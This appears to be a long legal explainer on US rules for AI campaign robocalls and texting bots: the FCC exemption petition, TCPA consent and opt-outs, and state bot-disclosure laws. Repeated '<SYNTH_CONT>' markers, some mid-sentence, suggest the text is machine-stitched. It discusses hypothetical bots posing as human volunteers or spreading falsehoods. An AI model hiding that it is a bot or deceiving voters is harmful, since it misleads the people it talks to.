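The polling argument is stronger. Most American adults no longer have a landline, so pollsters who use automated calls without consent can reach only a shrinking and relatively old part of the public. Human interviewers can phone everyone else, but they cost much more. AI interviewers could make polling a state legislative district affordable, for example.

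Reaching more people doesn't necessarily make a poll more accurate, because accuracy also depends on whether those who respond resemble those who don't, and people willing to talk to an AI may be unusual. If the same exemption led to many more political calls, more people might stop answering unknown numbers, which would hurt every pollster. The FCC could avoid some of that damage by exempting only genuine surveys. That would serve the petition's polling goal without letting campaigns use AI to ask strangers for votes or money.

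### Call volume and deception

The limit of three calls applies to each caller separately. Rouzer calls it meaningless because so many campaigns, committees and nonprofits could use the exemption. If 20 groups were active in a competitive district, a voter could lawfully receive 60 calls in a month, or two a day, and would have to opt out 20 times to stop them all.

Rouzer also objects to the 10-day delay in honoring those requests. A voter who asked a group to stop on October 25 could still have heard from it on Election Day, November 3. The cap would limit each group to three calls, so the delay matters mainly because there are so many groups.

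A coalition including the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, the Consumer Federation of America, Common Cause and Public Citizen predicted that the calls would "enrage a wide swath" of cellphone owners. That anger could limit the number of calls, since campaigns don't want to annoy people whose votes they need. It would restrain an outside group less if few voters have heard of it, especially if its calls attack a candidate.

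Anna Gomez, the only Democrat among the FCC's three active commissioners, told the Associated Press that the exemption would create "a tsunami of robocalls and misinformation." She said political groups that hide their donors had already used AI to make candidates appear to say inflammatory things.

Under the exemption, some state and federal laws against deceiving or intimidating voters would still apply, and a bot would have to identify who was responsible for the call. But Tim Harper, who leads the elections team at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, warned that the change could weaken a major deterrent.

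A 2020 case supports Harper. Jacob Wohl and Jack Burkman arranged robocalls to tens of thousands of prospective voters in majority-Black areas, falsely warning that people who voted by mail could face arrest and debt collection. Both men faced criminal charges, and the FCC fined them about $5.1 million under the TCPA, ABC News reports.

The FCC's case against Wohl and Burkman depended on the lack of consent for calls to mobile phones, so the agency didn't have to prove that their message was false or meant to deceive. Under the proposed exemption, callers like them could argue that they didn't need consent because their message was about voting. Prosecutors could still bring charges, but they would have to prove intent, which is harder.

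### What counts as a political call

EPIC also argues that there is "no workable definition" of a political call. A candidate's call asking for votes is easy to classify, but a drug company's call urging people to oppose a bill on drug prices is harder because its message is political and its motive is commercial. A survey that ends by offering campaign hats is also hard to classify because it changes from one kind of call to another.

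The FCC could draw a clearer line by defining political calls narrowly and exempting only those that name a candidate or a ballot measure in an upcoming election. But that would leave out calls urging people to phone their senator about a war, which are plainly political speech. A broader definition would include those calls, but would also make it easier for a company to present its sales effort as a public cause.

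The FCC can examine the script of a recorded message, but a conversational AI bot may change the subject in response to the voter. A call that begins with taxes could turn to merchandise after a few minutes, and the campaign might lose the exemption because of the bot's unscripted remarks.

### The FCC's power to grant exemptions

Congress allowed the FCC to exempt calls to mobile phones from the consent requirement only if they are "not charged to the called party," and the agency must impose any conditions needed to protect privacy. For home landlines, Congress specifically authorized exemptions for noncommercial calls. It did not single out noncommercial calls to mobile phones in this way, so the landline rules that the petition cites are a weaker precedent than they appear.

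The Dispute Index reports that Club for Growth accepts the no-charge condition. Meeting it would be difficult. For its existing mobile exemptions, the FCC also forbids calls that count against the recipient's plan limits. Unlimited calling is common, but some people still have prepaid phones with a fixed number of minutes, and a voter file doesn't show who they are. If the FCC applied the same condition here, each call that used someone's minutes would fall outside the exemption and could cost the campaign at least $500.

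A 2019 amendment requires every exemption to specify who may make the calls, who may receive them, and how many calls a caller may make to each person. The petition clearly specifies only the number of calls. It would let any caller contact anyone with a mobile phone, which hardly identifies a class of callers or recipients. The FCC could narrow the exemption, for instance to registered political committees calling registered voters.

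The FCC refused to exempt mortgage servicing calls, even though a mortgage company has an existing relationship with the borrower, which a political caller may not have. Kelley Drye's *TCPA FCC Petitions Tracker* lists a request for the full Commission to review that refusal.

If the FCC granted an exemption, campaigns could rely on it more safely than on the agency's interpretation of a word such as "call." *McLaughlin* lets trial judges reject the FCC's interpretations, but Congress gave the agency the power to grant exemptions. Judges would still decide whether an exemption met the statute's conditions and was constitutional.

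### *Barr* and an exception for political speech

In 2015 Congress amended the TCPA to allow robocalls to mobile phones to collect debts owed to or guaranteed by the federal government. The American Association of Political Consultants and other political groups wanted to make robocalls too. They sued, arguing that Congress had favored debt collection over political speech and that the courts should therefore strike down the whole ban on robocalls to mobile phones.

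Six justices agreed with the groups that the debt exception violated the First Amendment. But seven agreed that the remedy was to remove the exception and keep the ban, so political callers still needed consent, and collectors of government debt now needed it too.

In the lead opinion, Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote for four justices that the law was based on content because a call's legality depended on its subject. A content-based law must usually pass strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show a compelling reason for the law and to restrict no more speech than necessary. The government conceded that the debt exception couldn't pass.

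An exception for political calls would have the same defect, but would favor a different subject. If a candidate and a blood bank both phoned strangers with the same AI voice, the candidate could ask for votes without consent, but the blood bank would need consent to ask for donors. The blood bank could reasonably argue that the FCC had treated them differently based on what they wanted to say.

The FCC would reply that political speech is at the core of the First Amendment, but that probably wouldn't be enough, since the government usually can't favor a topic just because it is important. In *Police Department of Chicago v. Mosley* (1972), the Supreme Court struck down a ban on picketing near schools because it exempted labor disputes, although labor picketing is also protected speech.

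A court that followed Kavanaugh's reasoning in *Barr* would probably strike down an exemption limited to political calls, but the outcome isn't certain. Justice Sonia Sotomayor found the debt exception unconstitutional under a less demanding test, and three other justices would have upheld it. The case also concerned an exception that Congress wrote, and the Court didn't rule on the FCC's exemptions.

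Club for Growth could use *Barr* to challenge the current rules, arguing that if the FCC can't favor speech by subject, it can't let a pharmacy call about a prescription without consent while barring a candidate from doing the same about health care. One answer is that the existing exemptions depend largely on the relationship between the caller and the recipient. The Seventh Circuit upheld an Indiana robocall law for much the same reason in *Patriotic Veterans v. Zoeller* (2017), since the law's exceptions covered callers such as schools contacting parents and businesses contacting their customers.

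That answer is imperfect because the FCC also restricts what exempt callers may talk about. But if a court found the delivery exemption unconstitutional, the remedy in *Barr* suggests that it would strike down that exemption rather than create one for campaigns. McIntosh's argument about equal treatment could therefore succeed without freeing political callers from the consent requirement.

An exemption for all noncommercial calls would be easier to defend constitutionally, because courts let the government regulate commercial speech more strictly than other speech. It would also avoid some of the difficulty of defining "political," though the FCC would still have to separate commercial calls from the rest. But charities, churches and advocacy groups could then use AI to phone people without their consent, which would be harder to reconcile with the FCC's duty to protect privacy.

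A campaign that relied on an exemption before a court struck it down would have some protection. Kavanaugh wrote that nobody should be liable for government debt calls made while the exception for them was in force. But Congress had enacted that exception, and a plaintiff might argue that callers relying on an FCC order deserve less protection.

### No ruling by early December

The comment period ran from September 4 to October 19, 15 days before the election, and a ruling could come as soon as late October. Gomez objected that voters expect robocall rules to "hold steady while they decide how to vote." A spokesman for Brendan Carr, the FCC's Republican chairman, declined to comment to Reuters.

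On October 30, EPIC was still saying the FCC should deny Club for Growth's petition. The FCC appears not to have decided on it by early December.

The election is over, so the request is no longer urgent, and Gomez's objection to changing the rules just before an election no longer applies. But the FCC's notice doesn't include an end date for the proposed exemption, so the agency could still approve it for later campaigns. Gomez can't block it alone if the other two commissioners support it.

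## What counts as a voter's consent, and how it is withdrawn

A voter can consent to a campaign's texts by giving the campaign a phone number, without signing anything. A campaign usually has no consent to text a number it took from a voter file or bought from a broker. On Election Day, a voter could withdraw consent in any reasonable way, so "please leave me alone" probably worked as well as STOP. New FCC rules that took effect on November 25, 2026, let a campaign accept only STOP and six alternatives.

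The example campaign's platform probably isn't an autodialer, so consent is only a backup defense for its written texts. But if the bot calls voters' cell phones in the candidate's cloned voice, the campaign has no defense other than consent.

### The standard for noncommercial messages

The TCPA requires "prior express consent" without defining it. Mintz's *Telephone and Texting Compliance News* (2023) notes that telemarketers need this consent in writing. That means a signed agreement. For other messages, the FCC set a much lower standard in a 1992 order, reasoning that people who "knowingly release their phone numbers" have in effect invited calls to those numbers unless they say otherwise.

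This is a generous reading of "express," because a person who writes a number on a form may not have said anything about texts. In *Satterfield*, the Ninth Circuit described express consent as "clearly and unmistakably stated." Since *McLaughlin*, trial judges can reject the FCC's 1992 reasoning and look only at what the person agreed to. A campaign can avoid the argument by putting a sentence about automated texts next to the box for the phone number.

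In *Van Patten v. Vertical Fitness Group* (2017), the Ninth Circuit considered how far this kind of consent extends. Bradley Van Patten put his number on a gym membership application and soon canceled. Three years later, he got two texts inviting him back. The court ruled against him because the texts concerned the same subject he had given his number for. Canceling his membership didn't withdraw his consent, since he hadn't clearly told the gym to stop texting.

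The court also held that the sender has to prove consent. A campaign therefore needs a record of when each voter gave their number and what the form said. If it has only a spreadsheet of numbers from mixed sources, it could lose a lawsuit even to voters who did sign up.

### Three sources of phone numbers

Under the 1992 standard, a voter who enters her number on Jane Smith's website to volunteer has consented to texts about the campaign. A stricter judge would probably agree if the form mentioned texts. A donor who gives a number because the payment page requires one is a slightly harder case, since he may think the number is for reaching him if his card fails. But a text about the campaign is closely related to a donation to it, so the campaign would probably win.

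A number on a voter registration form is much weaker evidence of consent, because the voter gave it to an election office. The TCPA test is whether the person called agreed to the call, and a number can be public without its owner inviting automated texts. The FCC's advice to campaigns doesn't discuss registration forms, so this conclusion is inferred from the general standard. A campaign could argue that the voter released the number knowingly, especially if the form warned that campaigns can see the record.

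A broker can pass on a person's consent only if the person gave it. The FCC took that position in 2014 about GroupMe, a group-texting service whose users add their friends. The person who set up a group could relay the friends' consent, but GroupMe was still liable if the friends had never given it.

Consent also depends on whom the person agreed to hear from. The plaintiff in *Satterfield* had signed up for a free ringtone for her son and agreed to receive promotions from the ringtone company's affiliates and brands. The publisher Simon & Schuster then texted her an advertisement for a Stephen King novel. The Ninth Circuit held that she hadn't consented, because the publisher was neither an affiliate nor a brand of the ringtone company. If a broker's numbers come from people who agreed to hear from "marketing partners," a Senate candidate will have trouble arguing that the term includes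 the campaign.

In 2023 the FCC adopted a rule to stop telemarketers from using a single signature as consent for a long list of sellers. A federal appeals court struck down the rule in January 2025. The rule wouldn't have applied to appeals for votes, but it would have made the consent behind commercial lists easier to trace.

Consent can also be lost when a phone number changes owners, because the new owner hasn't agreed to receive the texts. Senders can check the FCC's Reassigned Numbers Database for whether a number may have changed owners since a given date. The FCC's *Rules and Regulations Implementing the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991* (2026), a draft order published that September, encourages banks to do this. A campaign reusing its 2022 volunteer list has at least as much reason to check.

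The example campaign took all its numbers from a voter file, so it would have no consent to rely on if a court found that its platform was an autodialer.

### Whether consent to texts covers a conversation with an AI

Suppose a different voter checks a box reading "Text me updates about Jane Smith's campaign." A month later, the voter asks about taxes, and the bot answers. The voter's consent probably covers the answer, because the test in *Van Patten* concerns the subject of the message, which is the same whether a person or a bot wrote it. The FCC's 2024 proposal would have made senders of autodialed texts disclose their use of AI when asking for consent. The agency would have had little reason to propose this if ordinary consent already excluded AI.

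A voter who agreed to receive "updates" could argue that the word means announcements, and that she never agreed to a conversation in which software records her opinions. This is a fair complaint about privacy but a weak one under the TCPA, both because she started the conversation and because the law regulates the messages a campaign sends, not what it learns from the replies.

A voter who agreed to texts hasn't clearly agreed to a phone call, and even less clearly to one that uses a clone of the candidate's voice. The 1992 standard might help the campaign if she had simply written down her number, but it helps less if the form was worded "text me," because she would then expect texts. A campaign that plans to use a cloned voice should disclose that on the form.

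Consent given to one campaign doesn't automatically extend to another. Campaigns often lend or sell their lists, but under *Satterfield* a volunteer for Smith has not agreed to hear from a Senate candidate in the next state. It is less certain whether Smith could use the same list in 2028. *Van Patten* suggests that consent doesn't expire just because three years have passed. Texts about a second race for the same seat would be much like the gym's invitation to return in that case, but a race for governor is arguably a new subject.

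### Whether a reply counts as consent

The 7,000 voters who wrote back did not consent to the opening text by replying, because the statute requires consent beforehand. The campaign has a better argument that they consented to the bot's answers, which came after their replies.

In the closest federal decision, the FCC ruled in 2015 that a store doesn't need prior written consent to reply when a person texts it to request information such as a coupon. The reply must be a single message, sent immediately, that contains only what the person asked for. If the stricter rules for advertising allow this, the ordinary consent standard should allow a campaign to answer a voter's question. That is an inference, since the FCC wasn't considering campaigns or chatbots.

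By the same reasoning, a voter who asks "Where does Smith stand on school vouchers?" has invited an answer about vouchers, and if she then asks about teacher pay, she has invited an answer about that too. She hasn't invited the donation link that the bot might add at the end, though a judge may not want to assess consent separately for each part of a friendly conversation.

Some replies invite very little further contact. A voter who texts "Who is this?" is asking for the sender's name, and one who texts "wrong number" isn't asking for anything. Vendors' published reply rates don't separate these replies from real questions, so a campaign that counts all 7,000 replies as consent is probably including some people who were annoyed or confused.

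The permission a voter gives by replying probably doesn't last long. The FCC's 2015 decision covered only an immediate answer. A campaign that texts "Have you voted yet?" three days later could cite the three-year gap in *Van Patten*, but Van Patten had applied to join a gym, while the voter had only asked a question. The bot can get clear express consent during the conversation if the voter says yes to "May we text you a reminder to vote?"

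### Withdrawing consent under the rules in force on Election Day

Since 2015 the FCC has held that people can revoke consent in any reasonable way that clearly expresses a wish not to hear from the caller again. It wrote this into its rules in 2024 and listed three methods that always counted: using an automated opt-out during a call, using a website or phone number the caller provides for opt-outs, and replying to a text with "stop," "quit," "end," "revoke," "opt out," "cancel" or "unsubscribe."

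These were examples, and senders couldn't require people to use a particular one, according to Mondaq's *FCC Extends Revoke All Consent Rule Effective Date*. If a voter could prove they had opted out some other way, the request was presumed valid unless the sender showed that, under all the circumstances, the voter hadn't made it in a reasonable way.

The sender had to honor a request to stop within a reasonable time, up to a maximum of ten business days. If a voter texted STOP on October 20, 2026, the tenth business day was November 3, Election Day. A campaign could therefore argue that it had no duty to honor requests made in the last two weeks of the race before the polls closed. This argument is weak for a bot because the ten days are a limit on what is reasonable, and a company whose software answers questions within 30 seconds would have difficulty justifying a two-week delay in processing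 "stop."

A sender may also text the voter once to confirm the opt-out. The FCC presumes that the voter's earlier consent covers this text if it arrives within five minutes, but the text can't contain any marketing or promotion. A generative bot could easily add a line such as "Smith cut property taxes" to the confirmation, so it needs firm instructions not to.

The most disputed part of the 2024 rules, the "revoke all" requirement, has not taken effect. It would treat a person's opt-out from one kind of message as an opt-out from every robocall and robotext from that sender that requires consent. The FCC's consumer bureau first postponed it to April 2026, then on January 6, 2026, postponed it again to January 31, 2027. Until then, senders can continue to limit an opt-out to one brand or type of call, according to Advertising Law Updates' *FCC Delays TCPA Consent Revocation Rule Again*. During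 the midterms, a campaign using an autodialer could therefore treat a STOP reply to a fundraising text as applying only to fundraising.

All these duties apply only if the message requires consent. The FCC's public guide, *Political Campaign Robocalls and Robotexts Rules*, says that callers "must" honor a request to stop when their calls or texts require consent, but that campaigns "should" honor STOP requests for political texts in general.

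In a 2026 Texas case, John Anderson, who represented himself, sued Monterey Financial Services for calling after he had told it to stop. The company's records showed four calls after his request, all placed manually. The court sided with the company, according to Kelley Drye's *TCPA Tracker* (2026). A campaign whose volunteers click to send each text could also argue that it sent its messages manually if it kept texting a voter who had replied STOP. It would probably succeed under section 227(b), though phone carriers have their own opt-out requirements.

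### The FCC's new opt-out rules

*The FCC Rewrote Its Robocall Rules Before They Ever Took Effect* (Gayed, 2026) reports that the FCC published its draft order on September 9, 2026, and adopted it on September 30 by a vote of 3–0. The FCC released the final order on October 1. The wording quoted in Wiley's *FCC Revises TCPA Rules for Informational Calls, Seeks Comment on Further Changes* matches the draft on the main points. The rules came too late for the midterms, but campaigns have had to follow them since November 25. They replaced the "revoke all" requirement, so the January 2027 date no longer matters.

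The order allows senders to treat an opt-out from an informational message as covering only that category of message. The FCC's main example is a bank customer who opts out of payment reminders and, under "revoke all," would also have lost her fraud alerts and security codes. In a survey that the American Bankers Association gave the agency, 62% of respondents worried about losing their bank's messages in this way.

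No commenter opposed the change. The National Consumer Law Center, which usually fights the banks and debt collectors on robocalls, supported it but wanted a condition. A joint proposal by the three groups, described by Dodd Frank Update, would have let a sender limit an opt-out to one category only if it told people about the limit and gave them a way to opt out of everything. The FCC let senders limit opt-outs to one category without requiring them to offer that option, and asked for comments on whether it should.

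The draft defines an "informational robocall" as any robocall, including an autodialed text, that contains no advertisement and isn't telemarketing. Its examples are mostly messages from banks, doctors, schools and utilities, but an appeal for votes or a plain request for a donation also fits the definition. The new rule therefore appears to cover most political texts that require consent.

The order gives examples of categories but doesn't define them. A campaign might divide its texts into fundraising, event invitations, surveys, reminders to vote and chats with the bot, and make a voter opt out of each separately. A court could reject such narrow categories. The FCC justified the change by saying that people often want some of a sender's messages and not others. That is true of fraud alerts and payment reminders, but few people who text STOP to a candidate's fundraising appeal still want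 the candidate's surveys.

A voter might opt out of more texts by writing "stop all texts from this campaign." The rule limits an opt-out to the category "to which the revocation was directed," and this request is directed at all of the campaign's texts.

Opt-outs from sales messages work differently. If a voter replies STOP to an autodialed text that advertises campaign hats, the campaign has to stop all telemarketing to her. The rule doesn't expressly require it to stop asking for her vote.

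The order's other major change lets a sender choose one or more of the three listed opt-out methods and ignore requests made any other way, as long as it clearly and conspicuously discloses its choice on the call or in the text. A sender that doesn't choose must still accept any reasonable request. The FCC's earlier proposal, by contrast, was meant to strengthen people's ability to revoke consent, according to Advertising Law Updates' *FCC Initiates Rulemaking to Bolster Consumers’ Consent Rights Under TCPA*.

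Many campaign texts already end with "Reply STOP to opt out." It isn't clear whether that line makes STOP the only valid way to opt out. The line discloses the method, as the sender must, but a voter could reasonably read it as one option among several. A campaign that plans to ignore requests made any other way would be safer saying that it accepts opt-outs only by a STOP reply.

The FCC's draft says that senders who choose a method for withdrawing consent don't have to process requests made "by any other means." Read literally, the rule would let a campaign name a website as the only method and ignore a voter who texts STOP. The FCC can't have wanted that in a two-way conversation, and it still advises campaigns to honor STOP.

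The FCC is considering further changes, including whether to shorten the ten-day limit. Comments were due on November 25, the day the new rules took effect, and replies are due on December 28. The bankers, debt collectors and consumer advocates suggested seven business days, with an exception for senders who can show that they need longer. Under that limit, a campaign would have had to act by Election Day 2026 on any opt-out it received by October 23, rather than October 20 under the current limit.

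Senders may currently use a texting system that can't receive replies if they state in each text that replies don't work and give another way to opt out. The FCC also asks whether to end that permission, perhaps only for telemarketing. A campaign texting bot has to receive replies to work, so the change would mainly affect campaigns that send mass texts from a separate one-way system.

The FCC also asks how opt-outs should apply to affiliates. The three groups suggested treating a division as a separate sender if it gets its own consent and always presents itself under its own name. They had companies in mind, but if the FCC applied the idea to politics, a voter who opted out of a state party's texts might still get texts from the party's committee for legislative races.

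### A voter who writes "please leave me alone"

A simple keyword filter that checks incoming texts for the seven opt-out words the FCC lists misses "Please leave me alone" and passes it to the bot as ordinary conversation. The bot may then apologize and ask the voter which issues matter most to her.

A filter that looks for the listed words anywhere in a text will unsubscribe people who ask "When does early voting end?", "Can I cancel my mail ballot?" or "Will Smith stop the mine?" A stricter filter that accepts only a text consisting of the word alone avoids this, but it will miss "please stop texting me."

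A language model can usually tell these messages apart because it processes the whole sentence and the messages before it. Once it recognizes a request to stop, the software has to end the conversation and add the number to a list that every vendor working for the campaign checks before texting.

The model will sometimes misjudge whether a message is an opt-out. "Leave me alone about taxes, what about schools?" probably isn't one. A vendor could have the bot ask what the voter meant, but people who want to be left alone dislike follow-up questions. It would be better to treat doubtful messages as opt-outs, send one confirmation, and let the voter write again if she wants to talk.

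Under the rules in force on Election Day, a campaign that needed a voter's consent would probably have had to treat the reply "please leave me alone" as withdrawing it, because the sentence is short and hard to misunderstand. The campaign's best precedents for arguing otherwise predate those rules. In *Viggiano v. Kohl's* (2017), a federal judge in New Jersey dismissed a suit by a customer who had answered the store's texts with sentences asking it to stop, instead of replying STOP as the store had instructed. The next year, in *ACA International v. FCC*, the federal appeals court in Washington suggested that it might be unreasonable for consumers to ignore a simple opt-out method and use an "idiosyncratic or imaginative" one.

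Those rulings came before the FCC's 2024 rules, which presume that an unlisted request is valid. The rulings also rest partly on the idea that an automated system can't be expected to interpret free text. A campaign can't easily make that argument about a four-word request if it advertises a bot that can discuss school funding in any language.

Since November 25, whether a campaign can keep texting a voter who replies "leave me alone" has depended on what it told her. If its texts clearly named an exclusive way to opt out, such as replying STOP, it can keep texting her. If they didn't, the old standard still applies and it should stop. Even then, it can argue that she opted out of only one category of message, though "leave me alone" sounds like a request to stop them all.

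Some businesses wanted the exclusive method because they suspected people avoid STOP on purpose. One commenter quoted in the draft accused litigants of choosing "ambiguous phrases designed to evade recognition" so they could sue. Some probably do, but the ordinary voters Carroll describes, who opt out in their own words, gain nothing by avoiding STOP. The FCC's solution deals with the litigants but disadvantages these voters. It made more sense for keyword filters than for software that can interpret the request.

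Ignoring such requests could be expensive if the platform turned out to be an autodialer. Suppose 140 of the 7,000 voters wrote something like "please leave me alone" and the bot sent each of them three more texts. At $500 per text, the campaign would owe $210,000 for those 420 messages. If the bot's records showed that the software had labeled a message as an opt-out and texted the voter anyway, the voter's lawyer would argue that the campaign broke the law knowingly, which could triple the damages to $630,000.

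## Whether a bot must say that it is a bot

No federal law specifically required campaign texting bots to identify themselves as bots during the 2026 midterms, and few states had a law that came close. The closest was New Jersey's, which since July 2020 has required bots that solicit support for a candidate to disclose at the start that they are bots, though a campaign could argue that the law doesn't cover text messages. North Dakota's law exempts AI-written text, and California's applies only to bots meant to deceive.

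### Disclosure without consent, and consent without disclosure

Whether voters have given a campaign permission to text them is a separate question from whether the campaign tells them that a bot is writing.

Suppose the example campaign's first text read, "Hi, I'm Jane Smith's AI assistant." All 100,000 recipients would know the sender was a bot, but none would have agreed to receive its texts. If the platform turned out to be an autodialer, the campaign would still owe at least $500 per text, because section 227(b) requires consent whether or not the bot identifies itself.

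Suppose a volunteer in New Jersey checks a box agreeing to texts about the campaign, then texts with a bot that calls itself "Jen." The campaign has the volunteer's consent but may have broken New Jersey's disclosure law, which makes no exception for people who agreed to be texted. The FCC's 2024 proposal would have linked consent and disclosure by requiring senders to mention AI when they asked for consent to autodialed texts.

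A voter who knows that a bot is writing may still not know who runs it. Stefanie Party, the Cleveland resident, told Javaid that even when an AI claims to give her good information, "I really have no idea who's on the other side."

### North Dakota and California

Javaid reported in July 2026 that campaigns in North Dakota and California must tell recipients in the first message if they are talking to a virtual assistant. Both states' laws are narrower, and neither mentions a first message.

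North Dakota Legislative Assembly's *House Bill No. 1167* (2025), which passed without a dissenting vote, requires political content made with AI "to visually or audibly impersonate a human" to prominently carry the words "THIS CONTENT GENERATED BY ARTIFICIAL INTELLIGENCE." The law doesn't apply to content that uses AI solely to generate text, so the example campaign's bot can send written answers about schools without the disclaimer.

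This exemption applies only if the content does not create "a new impersonation of human likeness or voice." The law is about impersonating how a person looks or sounds, so a lawyer would have a weak argument that a bot texting "Hi, it's Jane" fails this condition because it uses the candidate's voice in a loose sense. In *Trim*, the Ninth Circuit rejected a similarly figurative reading of "voice" under the TCPA.

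The spoken message in Smith's cloned voice needs the disclaimer in North Dakota because it audibly impersonates a human. The law has no exception for a candidate who approved the imitation or a voter who agreed to receive the message.

California's 2018 law, *Business and Professions Code section 17941*, applies only when a sender uses a bot to make a sale or influence a vote. The sender must also intend to mislead a person about the bot's artificial identity in order to knowingly deceive them about the content of the communication. A sender who discloses the bot isn't liable, but the law doesn't impose a general duty to disclose.

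A campaign could therefore name its bot Jen, let voters assume she is a volunteer, and stay within the law as long as Jen describes Smith's positions accurately. It would be in legal trouble if Jen posed as a nurse and falsely told voters that Smith's opponent had closed her hospital, because the fake identity would make the false story more believable.

Even a deceptive texting bot might not be covered, because the law applies only to bots that communicate "online." California's *Business and Professions Code section 17940* defines "online" as appearing on a "public-facing" website, web application or digital application. A phone's messaging app is a digital application, but a text to one voter isn't public in any ordinary sense.

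The definition of a bot causes another difficulty because it covers only automated accounts whose actions are all, or substantially all, "not the result of a person." ABTL (2019), writing for California litigators, suggested that a customer service account might not qualify if a human employee takes over after a few automated exchanges. With a campaign texting bot, a person starts the conversation and the software takes over.

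In the example campaign, people click to send 100,000 opening texts and the bot sends perhaps 35,000 replies. If one account sends them all, only 26% of its messages come from the bot. A voter's lawyer would instead count messages within each conversation, where the bot sends five out of six. A campaign that moved its bot to a separate system to protect its opening texts from the autodialer rules could no longer rely on the 26% figure, because the bot's account would be entirely automated.

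Assembly Member Lori Wilson tried to fix most of this with the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 410* (2025). The bill would have required a bot to disclose that it wasn't human when it first communicated with someone, whatever the sender's intent, and to answer truthfully if the person asked. It covered accounts and applications that a reasonable person could take for a human, including those that run on generative AI, and would have let state and local prosecutors seek $1,000 per violation.

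This California bill is close to the rule that NPR described, but it isn't law. It passed the Assembly and stalled in the Senate's appropriations committee in August 2025. The state's two-year session ended in November 2026, so the bill appears to have died in committee.

### The law New Jersey already has

New Jersey campaigns probably already had to disclose their use of AI, at least in some cases, when NPR reported that they "may soon" have to.

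New Jersey Legislature's *P.L. 2019, Chapter 486* (2020) prohibits using an online bot "to solicit support for any candidate, party or public question" unless the user discloses the bot clearly and conspicuously at the outset. The same duty applies to bots that sell or advertise merchandise, which would include campaign merchandise. The first version of the bill copied California's law, including its requirement of intent to deceive, but a state senate committee removed that requirement in November 2019. The rule is still in the 2026 edition of the state's statutes, under the heading *Notification relative to communication, interaction when using a bot*.

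A campaign can break New Jersey's law by not disclosing that its bot is a bot, even if everything the bot texts is true. A bot that only tells people where to vote may not be soliciting support, but one that explains why a candidate would be better for schools almost certainly is.

It is less certain whether the law covers texts. New Jersey defines "online" much as California does, but its list names mobile applications, which it defines as software that a person uses on a computer or mobile device. The app in which a voter reads texts fits that description. The campaign would argue that the application must also be "public-facing" and that a private conversation isn't. A court could accept this argument, but the law would then cover a bot that sends private messages on a social network and not one that sends the same words by text, a distinction that is hard to justify.

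The campaign could also argue, as in California, that people generate most of the account's messages. New Jersey's wording makes this a little harder, because only messages directly generated by a "live natural person" count, and writing the bot's instructions isn't enough.

The penalties are $2,500 for a first offense, $5,000 for a second and $10,000 for each one after that. If each conversation without the disclosure were a separate offense, the penalties for 100 of them would total $987,500. The attorney general can also ask a court to stop the bot. The law doesn't expressly let voters sue.

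A campaign can comply in a few words, but they should be clear. Defend Our Courts, the group that texted Wisconsin voters in April, called its bot "a virtual assistant." That is also a job title for people who do office work remotely, so "AI assistant" would be clearer. When a volunteer sends the opening text, an accurate disclosure might be "Reply with a question and our AI assistant will answer." The bot could repeat the disclosure in its own first message, in case a court thinks the bot's part of the conversation begins there.

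### New Jersey's 2026 bills

Bill A4729 would remove most of these doubts. It covers any software that simulates human conversation in text or speech and uses generative AI to give voters certain information, according to The National Law Review's *Proposed New Jersey Legislation Signals Expanding AI Compliance Obligations* (2026). The information includes election dates, registration, mail ballots and polling places. It also includes a candidate's accomplishments, policy positions and qualifications, which are most of what a campaign texting bot discusses. The bill doesn't require the bot to be an "online account" or to solicit support, so it would also apply to a neutral voter guide.

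Before delivering AI-generated content, the chatbot would have to identify it as such, clearly and in a way that suits the medium. The disclosure would also have to be hard for later users to remove, if that is technically feasible. This second requirement makes sense for a video but not for a text message, because anyone can copy the message without its first line. A first violation would cost $6,000 and each later one $12,000, so 100 undisclosed conversations could cost $1,194,000.

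Two of the bill's definitions could be disputed. It defines generative AI as producing unscripted output "with limited or no human oversight," so a campaign whose staff approved every reply might be exempt. For the bill's definition of a candidate, The National Law Review lists state, county, municipal and school district offices. If the definition leaves out federal office, a bot could describe a US House candidate's tax policy without a disclosure but would need one to give the address of a polling place.

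Alexander Schnall introduced A4729 in March 2026. It cleared a first committee and went to the Assembly's appropriations committee on May 11, the latest action recorded in Legilist's *A 4729* (2026). It doesn't appear to have become law by early December, but legislators can still pass it because the session runs through 2027. A companion bill, A4730, would require the same kind of notice from AI that deals with consumers, so it would cover a campaign's store but not its appeals for votes.

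Two other, identical New Jersey bills, S3702 and A4741, are much harsher. They would prohibit AI-generated or AI-altered communications meant to influence an election during the 90 days before it, according to LegiPlex's *New Jersey Senate Bill S3702* (2026). Campaigns would have to label their AI communications, and violators would face criminal penalties.

For the 2026 midterms, the 90 days would have begun on August 5. A campaign's texting bot could not have asked for votes from that date, even if it clearly identified itself as a bot, and campaigns have little use for a bot that must stop asking in early August. Legilist's *S 3702* (2026) shows the Senate version of the bill in committee since February 24, and FastDemocracy's *A 4741* (2026) shows the Assembly version in committee since March 19.

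### Chatbot laws elsewhere

By June 2026, 11 states had passed laws on chatbots that deal with the public (Eichen and Leong, *Chatbot laws*, 2026). Most of the laws cover particular kinds of chatbot, such as companion apps. The four broadest, in Colorado, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska, cover any conversational AI that is open to the public and mainly simulates human conversation. None of the four was in effect for the midterms. Colorado's duties begin on January 1, 2027 (Colorado General Assembly, *HB 26-1263*, 2026), and the other three states' duties begin on July 1, 2027.

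These laws could matter in 2028. The Nebraska Legislature's *Legislative Bill 525* (2026) requires whoever makes a chatbot available to disclose that it is AI if a reasonable person would otherwise believe it was human. A texting bot that writes like a friendly volunteer would need this disclosure. The attorney general can seek at least $1,000 per violation, up to $500,000 per operator, and private individuals can't sue.

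To avoid having to disclose that its bot is a bot, a campaign could argue that the bot isn't "accessible to the general public" because it talks only to people on a list, although anyone who learns the number may be able to text it. The campaign could also rely on an exemption for software designed to provide "outputs relating to a narrow and discrete topic." Convos builds its bots to draw only on the client's own material, which supports that argument. But a bot that discusses schools, taxes, policing and abortion covers a wide range of subjects, even if it relates them all to one candidate.

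Iowa's law has the same exemption and a strange rule on timing. For adults, the Iowa General Assembly's *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Services* requires either a disclaimer that stays visible or one that appears "after every three hours of continuous interaction." A text conversation has nowhere to keep a disclaimer visible, so a campaign would probably choose the second option. Under a literal reading, its bot could then chat with a voter for nearly three hours before mentioning AI. Marty Santalucia of Vector Political says some people talk to his firm's bot for hours, but very few would reach three.

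Iowa's law also places its duties on a person who "develops and makes" the service available, which may mean the vendor. Nebraska's law leaves out "develops," so a campaign that rents a bot is more likely to be responsible there.

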